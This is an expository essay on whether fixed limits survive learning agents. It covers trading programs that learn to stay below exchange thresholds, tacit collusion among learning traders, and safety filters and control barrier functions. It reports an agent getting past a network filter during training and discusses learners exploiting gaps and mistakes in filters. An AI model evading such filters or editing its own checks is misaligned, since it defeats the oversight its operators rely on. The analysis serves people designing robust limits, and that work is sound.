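Suppose a shop takes in $19,000 in cash each week and the owner deposits $9,500 twice a week. This is legal if she does it because she doesn't want that much cash in the shop, but it is a crime if she does it to avoid the report that US banks must file on cash transactions over $10,000. The deposits are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on amounts can't distinguish them. Software can flag the pattern, but people have to look for other evidence, such as a message about the reports or a sudden change of habit after a bank clerk mentioned them, and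 a court has to decide whether that evidence is convincing.

This is far too slow to stop a price crash, but it can discourage avoidance. A customer who deposits $9,500 is no longer sure to stay out of trouble, so fewer people gain by stopping just short of the threshold. But honest customers can no longer be sure that a deposit under $10,000 will raise no questions.

A ban on evasion makes sense for cash because the government wants the reports and gains nothing from smaller deposits. It would work badly for China's order rates because the exchanges want firms to slow down and would end up punishing some for doing so. It would also be awkward for chips, because if the US had banned companies from designing a chip to meet the export limits, Nvidia could not have known which chips it was allowed to sell.

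According to Simmons & Simmons, Chinese exchanges reserve the power to classify other cases as high-frequency trading, which avoids the question of motive. The European Commission's power to classify AI models doesn't depend on motive either. Officials still have to judge what an account or a model does, but not why someone kept it below a threshold. This could help considerably with programs that learn by trial and error. A program might settle at 299 orders a second because higher rates earned less, even though nobody at the firm had told it about the threshold or meant to evade it.

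## Whether AI systems learn to work around limits

In reinforcement learning, a program tries various actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually chooses more often the actions that led to the highest rewards. A firm that trains a program to trade would normally use profit as the reward. If crossing a threshold brings a fine, profit drops, and the program shifts towards actions that avoid the fine. The threshold affects learning in the same way as anything else in the market that changes profits, such as a shortage of buyers.

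### A learner that pays a fine above 300

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program earns $1 for each order it sends and can send up to 500 a second. The exchange charges it $1,000 for every second in which it sends more than 300. The program chooses a target rate, but network delays and other accidents make the actual rate vary around it. The differences follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so about two-thirds of them are smaller than σ.

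If the target is *m* orders below the threshold, the average reward per second, in dollars, is

300 − *m* − 1,000 × (the chance of overshooting the target by more than *m*)

A smaller margin earns more from orders but brings more fines. The best compromise is

*m* = σ × √(2 ln(399/σ))

| Standard deviation of misses (σ) | Best margin (*m*) | Best target | Chance of a fine each second |
|---|---|---|---|
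| 1 | 3.5 | 296.5 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 14.8 | 285.2 | 0.15% |
| 20 | 48.9 | 251.1 | 0.7% |

With no noise, the program would send exactly 300 orders a second. The size of the fine matters much less than the noise, provided the fine is large enough to deter. At σ = 5, raising the fine from $1,000 to $10,000 widens the best margin only from 14.8 to 18.3. A fine of $100 would not deter the program, which would earn most by sending 500 orders a second and paying the fine every time. More precise programs should therefore operate closer to the threshold, even if the exchange raises the fine.

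The program isn't given this formula. In a simple version, it keeps an estimate of the reward for each target, in steps of 5. After each second, it moves the estimate for the target it used a tenth of the way towards the reward it just received. It usually picks the target with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random. A few tries above 300 are enough to give those targets very low estimates.

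At σ = 5, the best of these targets is 285, which earns $283.65 a second on average, compared with $279.97 for a target of 280. But a single fine cuts the program's estimate for 285 from $285 to $185. The program then switches to 280 and tries 285 again only when it picks it at random. It needs 29 such tries without another fine before 285 looks better again. Bad luck can therefore keep a learner at a wider margin than the most profitable one for a long time.

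### Two speculators that learn to hold back

Trading programs that learn can also adapt to one another. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied whether such programs can learn to restrain competition without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

For example, suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth $12 more than its expected price, and each unit either buys raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 4 units, the price rises by $8, and each earns 4 × $4 = $16. If both hold back and buy 3, the price rises by only $6 and each earns $18. But if one then buys 4.5 units while the other still buys 3, the first earns $20.25 and the second only $13.50. Each has a reason to buy more, so restraint is hard to maintain.

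In the simulations, two programs repeatedly trade a new asset whose value they know. Other traders place random orders, a market maker sets the price, and another group of investors trades on price alone. Each program sees the previous price and value and the current value, then picks one of 15 order sizes. It has to estimate the immediate and later rewards for each of 46,500 combinations of situation and order size. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, and each run continued until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

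The programs learned to hold back in a wide range of conditions. With few random orders and many investors who ignored news, they earned about 10% more than traders competing with each other would, which was roughly three-quarters of the largest possible gain from collusion. Prices became less informative, and other people found it harder to trade without moving prices.

The reason for this restraint depended on the amount of noise. With little noise, the previous price shows whether the other program traded heavily. When the researchers pushed the price slightly with an unexpected order, the programs did not respond. After a larger push, both programs traded heavily for about two rounds, which reduced both their profits, and then held back again. This response works as a punishment for trading heavily. The extra profit disappeared when the researchers stopped the programs from observing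 the previous price, which is strong evidence that the punishment sustained it.

When there is a lot of noise, a program can infer little from the price about what the other program did. The programs still held back, but for the same reason that the fined program above switched to 280. A large order that coincides with random orders in the same direction can lose a lot of money, and the program then avoids large orders. A lucky profit has a less lasting effect, because the program repeats the order until the luck averages out. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity". When they forced one program to trade heavily for a round, the other did not react.

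Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion by definition requires a secret agreement. That is a fair complaint about the word and may matter in court, but it doesn't change what the programs did.

The simulated market has no price band or halt, so it can't show how learners respond to one. But a program that learns to react when the price passes a level set only by another program's behaviour could probably learn a fixed, published threshold. These programs learned to hold back, which would make the price less likely to reach a band because it moves less when news arrives.

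The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second during US trading hours, even 20 million rounds would take more than three years. On the researchers' computers, each experiment took at most six hours. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. A firm could therefore add a new limit to its simulator and train a program to adapt to it before the limit takes effect, if the simulator resembles the real market closely enough.

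Newer methods may need far fewer rounds. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that programs setting product prices could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or less than 14 hours at one period per second. In 36% of the simulations, the programs learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Product pricing is simpler than trading on noisy prices, so the comparison with Dou and colleagues is only rough.

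### Strategies that learners rarely try

A learner can't adopt a profitable strategy that it never tries. Tran and Yu (2026) tested this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, using reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices against a scripted rival that undercut them. The models learned to match the rival's cuts, but none learned to wage the costly price war that would have deterred it. A price war would have been profitable, but the models rarely tried one. When the researchers forced price wars during training, the models learned to wage them, though in three of four runs they did so only in situations similar to the forced ones.

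To test whether agents punish a rival that deviates from its usual behavior, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one agent to deviate in the copy, and compared the two markets. In their trading market, simple learners like those Dou and colleagues used held back, but they did not punish. An agent that deviated gained 23% of a normal round's competitive profit, and its rival did not respond. With very little noise, the rival responded weakly and deviating was still profitable. These results may be consistent with those of Dou and colleagues, who found punishment only when a substantial number of investors ignored news, because this market had no such investors.

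Learners should therefore find some responses to a limit much sooner than others. Random trial and error will soon produce a change as small as reducing an order rate from 310 to 290. The Shenzhen strategy of pushing a share up to its limit makes money only the next morning, and a failed attempt loses money, so a learner might abandon it before it ever succeeds. A language model could also read about the strategy and try it deliberately, but Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never waged them.

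### Simulated markets with price limits

Only a few simulations combine AI traders with a price limit. The closest to a test is *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026). It simulates a market with a 10% daily limit, like China's, in which one large trader faces 20,000 small ones who tend to buy shares that have risen. The researchers trained the large trader by an evolutionary method, which repeatedly varies a program and keeps the versions that earn the most over 2,000 trading days.

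The program learned a form of market manipulation that nobody had written into it. It bought shares for about 26 days, then spent 38 days buying and selling at the same time to push the price up. It sold gradually over the next 130 days, waited about 28 days and started again. Its average return was 36.7% with the daily limit and 37.6% when the researchers removed it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

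The limit hardly affected this strategy, perhaps because the scheme takes most of a year and depends little on a 10% move in one day. But the researchers did not retrain the program after they removed the limit, so the comparison shows only how the strategy it had already learned performs without the limit. The program might have learned a different strategy if the limit had never existed.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied a different problem. They recorded how three commercial language models responded to news while holding a share, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. All three models sold everything after one fake headline. With 400 such agents, the headline crashed the market in every run.

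The pause that US exchanges apply to large companies' shares did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. This may be because all the agents' orders arrived within one decision cycle, while a US pause normally starts only after 15 seconds at the edge of the price band. The agents got past the pause by acting quickly and alike, without any adaptation. A halt that froze orders without waiting for a language model to respond prevented the crashes, and so did strict loss limits outside the models.

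The 2026 survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* also warns that learning agents trained on similar data may share their errors, so a market that copes well with independent mistakes may not cope with identical ones. But Wang and Saxena's agents did not learn from one run to the next, so their results can't show whether a halt that worked the first time would still work after agents had learned to sell before it.

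In *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026), language models trade under a 10% daily limit, but the limit is only a background rule. None of these experiments directly tests adaptation to a limit. Researchers could do so in existing simulators by training one group of programs with the limit and another without it, then comparing their trading. They could also measure how fast the programs adapt by moving the limit from 10% to 7% and counting the rounds until behaviour changed. However, a program might exploit some feature of a simulated market that real markets lack.

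### What the IMF and the Bank of England have said

Official bodies have recommended changes to limits before anyone has measured whether AI systems learn to work around them. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (Abbas, Conde Vitureira and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, examines the effects of AI on capital markets. According to TelecomTalk, the report recommended that authorities improve their responses to volatile markets, including circuit breakers. A 2025 IMF blog post based on the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile*, also mentions margin requirements, the collateral that traders must provide against possible losses.

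The evidence behind these recommendations is mostly about how widely firms use AI. Diaby and Lim explain in *Analyzing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Capital Market Activities* that its use in capital markets was still "relatively nascent", so the chapter they co-wrote draws on alternative data, including job-market data from LinkedIn. IMF staff also consulted investors, technology companies and regulators, according to CNBC Africa. Job data can show that firms are hiring people with AI skills, but not how a program trades when a halt is near. The IMF's advice to strengthen halts is a precaution based on a forecast, but it may still be sound because changing a limit can take years.

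The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that AI is likely to transform many parts of the UK economy. According to Treasury Today (2025), the committee also warned of market manipulation and acknowledged a "high degree of uncertainty" about how the technology will develop. A 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA found that three-quarters of UK firms already used AI, but it covered any use of AI, so it doesn't show how many firms let a program learn to trade.

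A year later, a parliamentary committee criticised the Bank for a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, replied in a letter published on 16 April 2026 that the Bank was running scenario analysis and simulations and working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading. The tests will cover herding, in which many agents make the same trade, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* quotes Breeden as saying the analysis would help the Bank's stress tests include a wide range of plausible outcomes. The letter describes work in progress and gives no evidence that AI traders have made a halt fail.

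AI agents already trade for the public. By September 2026, the US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts that used them, according to Wang and Saxena. This makes herding easier to imagine, but we can't tell from the number of accounts whether the agents learn from their results or follow a fixed model's decisions.

### One incident outside markets

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had got past a network filter during a training run. People then stopped the run. The incident is evidence that a fixed limit can fail during training and that people may still have to step in when it does.

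Getting past the filter once doesn't by itself show that the agent had learned to do so. A learning system tries many actions, and one may succeed by accident, just as the trading program in the example sometimes sends more than 300 orders. If the agent had learned from its success, it should have repeated the action more often afterwards, especially if the action increased its reward. To measure this, researchers would need records from many runs, including runs in which getting past the filter brought no reward.

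A single incident also can't show whether filters fail in one run in ten or one in ten million. Stopping the run was sensible, but it prevented anyone from observing whether the behaviour would have become more common.

### Reasons to doubt that trading programs will adapt

Most trading programs probably don't learn on their own. People write, test and adjust their rules, and may decide not to exploit a limit even when doing so would be profitable. The IMF described AI in capital markets as nascent, which supports this view, but that description dates from 2024. Dou and colleagues add that learning by trial and error in a live market is slow and expensive.

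Real firms also face penalties that a simulated program does not. The program in the example loses $1,000 and carries on, while a real firm could lose its licence and its staff could face criminal charges. A cautious firm might cap its program at 200 orders a second, far below the legal threshold, and not let the program change the cap. The program would then never learn how profitable it is to send 299 orders a second.

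But not everyone will build in such a cap. Wang and Saxena examined code from seven academic projects that use language models to trade, and none enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These research projects are weak evidence about professional firms, but developers of new trading agents often copy published designs.

Strategies can also adapt to limits under human control. Suppose a firm's staff test a thousand versions of a strategy on past prices and keep the most profitable one. If a daily limit shaped those prices, the chosen version may exploit the limit without anyone noticing. This process closely resembles the evolutionary training that Zhou and colleagues used, except that people run it. Large investors in Shenzhen adapted to price limits without AI.

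## Fixed limits that hold whatever the actor learns

Traders, chip designers and programs that learn by trial and error can all find out where a threshold lies. Some limits work just as well against an actor that knows everything about them, because they make the harmful act impossible instead of just discouraging it. To design such a limit, engineers work out the worst that any command could do and whether there would still be time to prevent the harm, so they don't have to predict which command the actor will choose.

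### The highest speed from which a car can stop

Suppose a car is heading for a wall *d* metres away. An automatic system can cut the engine at once, but the brakes need *t* seconds to respond. They then reduce the car's speed by *a* metres per second every second. At speed *v*, the car covers *vt* metres before the brakes respond and *v*²/(2*a*) metres while they slow it down. It stops in time if

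*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

so the highest safe speed is

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

With a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking of 6 m/s² and a wall 30 metres away, the car can stop in time from a speed of at most about 16.2 m/s, or 58 km/h. At that speed, it travels 8.1 metres during the delay and 21.9 metres while braking.

The combinations of speed and distance that satisfy the first formula make up the safe set, the states from which an available action can still prevent the harm. A safety filter passes the driver's commands as long as they keep the car in the safe set, and otherwise brakes. At 16.2 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, the filter brakes whether the driver is cautious, drunk or a program with a million hours of practice.

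The permitted speed drops as the car nears the wall, to 8.4 m/s at 10 metres, but nobody has to revise the rule. Ashby's law of requisite variety allows a single response to every possible command here, because a stationary car is always an acceptable result.

### Sha's Simplex architecture

The same idea lets engineers use software that nobody can prove correct. The computer scientist Lui Sha set it out in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes the design, called the Simplex architecture, which normally runs a high-performance controller and switches when necessary to a high-assurance one that is simple enough to verify.

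*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates a fixed limit with a sorting task. Engineers have a slow method, bubble sort, that they can prove correct, and a fast program with no such proof. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item. It then checks in a single pass whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever does the fast sorting, even if it is a person.

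A steering command is harder to check, because the right command may be unknown. Sha's solution is to let a command through if the simple controller could still stabilise the system afterwards. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. The main controller should keep the plane in conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha also gives the example of a pump that lets a patient request morphine after surgery. Engineers can't verify the patient, so they have to make the pump safe for any sequence of button presses.

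Some newer designs depend on knowing more about the main controller. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, a 2026 paper, points out that one earlier method needs a Lyapunov function for the main controller, which is a mathematical measure that falls as a system settles. Such a function is hard to find for a controller that learns. Sha's approach avoids this problem by requiring a proof only for the simple parts.

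Sha requires the simple controller to run on time and to keep working despite faults elsewhere. The complex software must also be unable to corrupt the simple controller or the software that switches between the two. Similarly, a filter on a learning program is a fixed limit only if the program cannot edit it.

### The barrier condition

A filter that does nothing until the last moment and then brakes fully makes the ride rough. A control barrier function lets the filter intervene gradually. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes the safe set with a function *h*(*x*) of the system's state *x* that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. For the car, *h* can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If the brake delay is ignored, this distance is *d* − *v*²/(2*a*).

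The barrier condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes over time. On the right, α is a function that equals zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. So the safety margin may shrink quickly while it is large, only more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero.

Suppose a car travelling at 12 m/s can brake at up to 6 m/s², and α(*h*) is half of *h*. At full braking, the car needs 12 metres to stop. If it brakes at *B* m/s², its margin *h* changes at −12 + 2*B* metres per second, so the condition requires *B* to be at least 6 − *h*/4.

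| Distance to the wall | Margin *h* | Least braking allowed at 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 36 m | 24 m | none |
| 30 m | 18 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 18 m | 6 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 0 m | 6 m/s² |

The filter picks the command closest to the driver's that satisfies the condition. If a driver 30 metres from the wall is already braking at 2 m/s², the filter changes nothing. If the driver is instead holding a steady speed, the filter brakes at 1.5 m/s².

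Ames and colleagues explain that any sufficiently smooth controller that always satisfies the condition will keep the system in the safe set. This guarantee holds however the controller chooses among the permitted commands, so the controller can keep learning. Some earlier methods were stricter than necessary because they did not let the margin shrink anywhere. Under such a rule, the car could hardly approach the wall even from a kilometre away.

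### What the guarantee depends on

If rain halves the braking to 3 m/s², a car that the filter has allowed to reach 16.2 m/s at 30 metres needs about 52 metres to stop and hits the wall at roughly 11.5 m/s. The filter worked as its designers intended, but its guarantee holds for any driver only if the car can brake as hard as they assumed. If they had assumed a wet road, the limit at 30 metres would have been 12 m/s, about a quarter lower, even on dry days. For ice, with braking of 1 m/s², it would have been about 7.3 m/s.

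Measurements can be wrong too. If the sensor reads 30 metres when the wall is 25 metres away, the car hits the wall at 7.7 m/s even on a dry road. Worn brakes can also make the limit fail. The last row of the table requires braking at 6 m/s², and if the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s², no command satisfies the condition and the supposed safe set is not safe.

Ames and colleagues note that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly out of the safe set, controllers that satisfy the barrier condition bring it back. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses how well the method copes when the real system departs from the model. Returning to the safe set doesn't undo a crash, so designers should draw the boundary some distance before the point where harm begins. For example, treating a wall as 2 metres closer than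 it is leaves 2 metres for errors.

The safe set also has to cover every harm that matters. A filter that measures only the distance ahead does not protect a cyclist beside the car. This is the same gap in coverage that makes displacement possible, and a learning program could find it simply because the filter blocks no actions there.

### Learning behind a filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on putting filters around learning programs, describes two places for such a filter, which it calls a shield. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after the learner replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. Both need a simplified model of the environment.

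In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software calculates the shield once, before training begins, and nobody has to update it as the agent improves. In one test world, the agent must avoid an adversary on a grid. The calculation assumes the adversary makes the worst possible moves, so the agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning from being caught.

People often worry that filters make learners perform worse. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, say this often happens when engineers add the filter only after training. The controller keeps issuing commands that the filter overrides, and the system may chatter, or jerk back and forth between the controller's commands and the filter's. In experiments with simulations and a small drone, they found that a controller trained with the filter could learn to account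 for it.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that a perfect filter doesn't reduce the long-run reward of the best safe strategy. A perfect filter steps in only when an action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set, so every safe strategy is still available and earns as much as it would without the filter. The filter also turns every unsafe strategy into a safe one, so the best strategy an agent can learn behind it is the best safe strategy. The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that training starts in the safe set and that the environment's rules don't change. The last assumption would rarely hold in a market, where other traders also adapt.

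Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated robot car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, or circle quickly without touching the walls. Before each action, one filter ran a simulation to check whether a backup controller could still stop the car. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The other filter used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than two standard methods that had no filter. Agents with either filter earned at least as much reward as those methods did.

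The neural network is a compromise because, according to Oh and colleagues, calculating the safe set exactly is impractical for systems with more than six continuous quantities, and their test environment had over 40. The simulating filter avoided this difficulty because a stopped car is known to be safe, but many systems, such as an aircraft in flight, can't just stop.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by adding an opponent. Four-legged robots raced to reach each other's touchdown line on a small field, and a robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the robots to play with the filter in place. These robots won 76.5% of their simulated games against robots trained by other methods.

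They also broke a safety rule in 10% of those games. The filter was a learned approximation, so the guarantee for perfect filters did not apply. Against a human opponent, a real robot avoided violations in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender.

Wu and colleagues then added the same filter to four kinds of robots trained without it. Violations fell for all four, but their win rates changed by at most 7.4 percentage points and stayed far below those of the robots trained with the filter. The robots kept proposing unsafe moves, and the filter's frequent corrections interfered with their play. A fixed filter can limit an actor that has never encountered it, but the actor needs time to learn to perform well with it.

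### Operating at the boundary

The trading program in the earlier example learned to keep a margin below 300 orders a second because accidentally exceeding that limit brought a large fine. Suppose the exchange instead discards every order above 300 and charges nothing. With the same random variation of about 5 orders, a program that aims for 285 orders a second earns about $285 a second, while one that aims for 320 earns almost exactly $300. The program therefore has no reason to leave a margin and should operate at the limit nearly all the time.

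*FAITH* (2026) trains agents behind a filter and uses a similar reward. The reward depends on the action the filter finally carries out, with no penalty for proposing an unsafe one. Wu and colleagues found that their robots learned to avoid unnecessary corrections, presumably because corrections made them play worse. But an agent can avoid corrections and still operate right at the boundary.

This doesn't matter if the filter is perfect, since every state in the safe set is safe, but it matters a lot if the filter makes mistakes. Suppose a filter checks 50 commands a second, as the one on the real robot did, and wrongly passes one in a million of the commands it checks at the boundary. An agent that spends 1% of its time there will get a bad command through about once every 23 days, while one that is always there will get one through about every five and a half hours. If the mistakes also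 earn a reward, a learner may return to the situations where they occur, making them even more frequent.

Engineers therefore need to test an approximate filter with agents that work at the boundary, preferably including some rewarded for breaking through. They can't judge the filter by its record with cautious users.

### A limit on many small deviations

Some harms build up gradually, with no single moment at which a filter could stop them. If an alarm at a fuel depot sounds when more than 50 litres go missing in one day, a thief can take 50 litres every day, or 18,250 a year, without setting it off.

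A cumulative alarm adds up the losses. Each day it takes the number of litres missing, *x*, subtracts an allowance *b* for ordinary losses, and adds the result to a running sum *S*, which never drops below zero:

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *x* − *b*)

The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds *h*, a fixed number here and not the safety margin above. After *n* days, the sum is at least as large as the total loss minus *bn*. If the alarm has stayed silent, the sum is at most *h*, so

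total loss ≤ *h* + *bn*

This holds no matter how the thief spreads out his thefts or how well he knows the rule. With an allowance of 10 litres and an alarm level of 200, a thief who takes 50 litres a day sets off the alarm on the sixth day.

| Period | *b* = 10, *h* = 200 | *h* doubled to 400 | *b* doubled to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 500 litres | 700 litres | 800 litres |
| 1 year | 3,850 litres | 4,050 litres | 7,500 litres |
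| 10 years | 36,700 litres | 36,900 litres | 73,200 litres |

The alarm level *h* limits how much the thief can take in a burst, and he can use it up only once. The allowance *b* is available again every day, so over the years it accounts for nearly all of the undetected loss.

The depot can't set the allowance to zero, because some fuel evaporates and meters are imprecise. If these ordinary losses average 6 litres a day, any allowance below 6 will eventually cause a false alarm. An allowance of 10 lets the thief take about 4 litres a day on top of the initial 200, or about 1,660 litres in the first year. The owner needs better seals and meters to lower *b* and reduce that amount.

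The guarantee applies to each alarm separately. A thief with access to ten depots can take ten times as much, unless another alarm adds up the losses from all ten.

### Hard caps on trading orders

An exchange can't give a guarantee like the car's for share prices, because it can stop trading but can't ensure that there will be buyers when trading resumes. A trading firm is better placed to limit its own orders, because it controls the last step before they reach the market and can block any that would exceed a set total.

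Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, had no such block on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers. The old code on that server no longer counted how many shares it had bought or sold, so it kept trading after customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

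The account that collected these trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. At the average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so a block at that level might have stopped ordinary business. But even a block at $200 million would have stopped the orders in about 80 seconds. If Knight had then lost the same proportion of its positions as it actually did, it would have lost around $14 million.

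People could not make up for the missing block. The SEC found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Senior employees saw the positions growing, but their screen did not show the limits. Trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too.

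A cap on the total would have worked even if no one knew the cause. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it had responded with changes aimed at that particular error.

Citigroup had hard blocks, which traders can't override, when one of its London traders made a mistake on 2 May 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader meant to sell shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units. This created a $444 billion basket of orders to sell 349 different stocks.

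The hard blocks stopped 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion. The trader also received 711 warnings in one window, where only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that the system allowed traders to override. Further checks stopped or suspended most of the remaining orders. A program was spreading the sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice the mistake and cancel the orders about 14 minutes after placing them. By then it had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the PRA, the UK's banking supervisor, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

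The main hard block capped each order separately at $2 billion. The intended orders averaged about $166,000, so an order could be 12,000 times too large and still pass. A basket of 349 orders could have reached $698 billion without any order exceeding that limit. Citigroup's New York desk had a $4 billion hard block on the value of a whole basket, but the London desk did not. The FCA concluded that such a block would have stopped every order.

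Another check suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. The check suspended only eight orders. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold within four days of the incident and added the basket limit in London within eleven.

Both cases began with errors, so they can't show how well hard caps work against someone trying to get around them. A trader who wanted to exceed Citigroup's new $4 billion basket limit could enter five baskets of $3.9 billion each, and every one would pass. A $4 billion cap on the day's total would block the second basket if it counted all of the trader's accounts and every route to the market.

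## Limits that recalibrate themselves

Citigroup's staff tripled one threshold during the turmoil of March 2020, and it was still at that level two years later. A limit that recalibrates itself avoids this neglect because nobody has to remember to change the number. The simplest design moves the reference price but keeps the permitted distance from it fixed. A more flexible one uses a formula to change the distance as markets become calmer or more volatile. A limit could also learn how to respond from what actors do, but for financial markets this seems to exist only as a proposal.

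### CME's rolling limits

CME Group, which runs the E-mini and many other futures contracts, recalculates the permitted price move for several of its products each day by multiplying the previous day's settlement price (the official closing price of a futures contract) by a fixed percentage. According to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*, the percentage for energy products is 10%, so if oil settled at $70, the permitted move is $7.

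The exchange then sets the upper limit $7 above the lowest price of the past 60 minutes and the lower limit $7 below the highest. If oil has traded between $68 and $71, it can rise to $75 or fall to $64. At either price, trading stops immediately for two minutes, without the 15-second wait that US share bands allow. In the last five minutes of the day, the halt lasts five seconds.

The 60-minute window restarts after every halt. Suppose oil falls from $71 to $64 in ten minutes, triggering a halt. Oil can then reopen at $64 and fall another $7. Without the restart, $64 would remain the lower limit until the $71 price was an hour old. The restart keeps the market from getting stuck at an outdated price, but it also lets the price move past the old limit after a two-minute halt instead of a wait of up to an hour.

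CME adds a fixed limit to the rolling one for share-index futures at night. The rolling limit halts trading for two minutes after a 3.5% move within an hour, but it can't cap the total move. The fixed limit does, and CME Group's *What are Price Limits and Price Banding?* puts it at 7% in either direction.

CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes the exchange's check for shorter bursts, which pauses a contract if the price moves by a preset number of ticks, the smallest steps in which a price can change, within a preset time. During the pause, traders can enter and cancel orders while the system calculates the price at which the market would reopen. If this price is inside a new, wider range, trading resumes. Otherwise, the pause continues and the system checks again, up to a maximum number of times. If an order to trade at any available price would set off a pause, the system instead cancels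 the order and keeps the market open.

All these limits move with the price, but their widths don't respond to volatility. When oil prices swung wildly in March 2020, staff at NYMEX, CME's exchange for energy contracts, had to widen the rolling limit for crude oil themselves. They raised it from 7% to 15% on 19 March, effective immediately (NYMEX, 2020). They could act that quickly because the exchange's rules already gave them emergency powers.

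### Scaling a threshold to volatility

A formula could have made that change without the staff. For example, an exchange could set its halt threshold at ten times the average daily price move of the past 20 days. In early February 2020, when the S&P 500 moved by about 0.7% a day, the formula would have produced the 7% threshold that US exchanges use. But if the average move rose to 3%, the threshold would be 30%, too high to stop the falls for which people most wanted a halt. After a long calm period with moves of 0.3%, the threshold would shrink to 3%, and ordinary bad news might trigger a halt. A scaled threshold therefore needs a fixed floor and ceiling.

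ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, has proposed a slower form of scaling. Draft rules in its *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025) would require each exchange to write down a method for setting its halts and price bands. Exchanges should consider how heavily an instrument is traded, how volatile it is and how often the limit was triggered in previous years. They would review the method at least once a year and plan for cases in which staff have to override the numbers.

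The number of past triggers is a doubtful guide for setting a threshold once traders adapt. If they learn to stop just short of the threshold, the count drops, as it would in a calmer market. A reviewer who saw only the count might leave the threshold alone or even loosen it.

An exchange could also measure volatility directly and halt trading when it gets too high, however far the price has moved. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) uses a mathematical model to compare this with an ordinary halt, which stops trading if the price crosses a preset level during the day. Investors in the model estimate how likely an ordinary halt is, and their expectations affect the price, which in turn changes the likelihood. This produces a magnet effect, in which volatility rises as the price nears the level. Volatility rises less when a preset level of volatility triggers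 the halt instead.

This result is theoretical, and Lera and colleagues present it as a first step towards better halts. Their volatility threshold changes what the exchange measures, but it is still a fixed limit. It could also miss some crashes. If volatility means how much the one-minute price changes differ from their average, a price that falls by exactly 0.1% every minute has zero volatility, even though it loses about 7% in 70 minutes.

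### Margin that rises in a crisis

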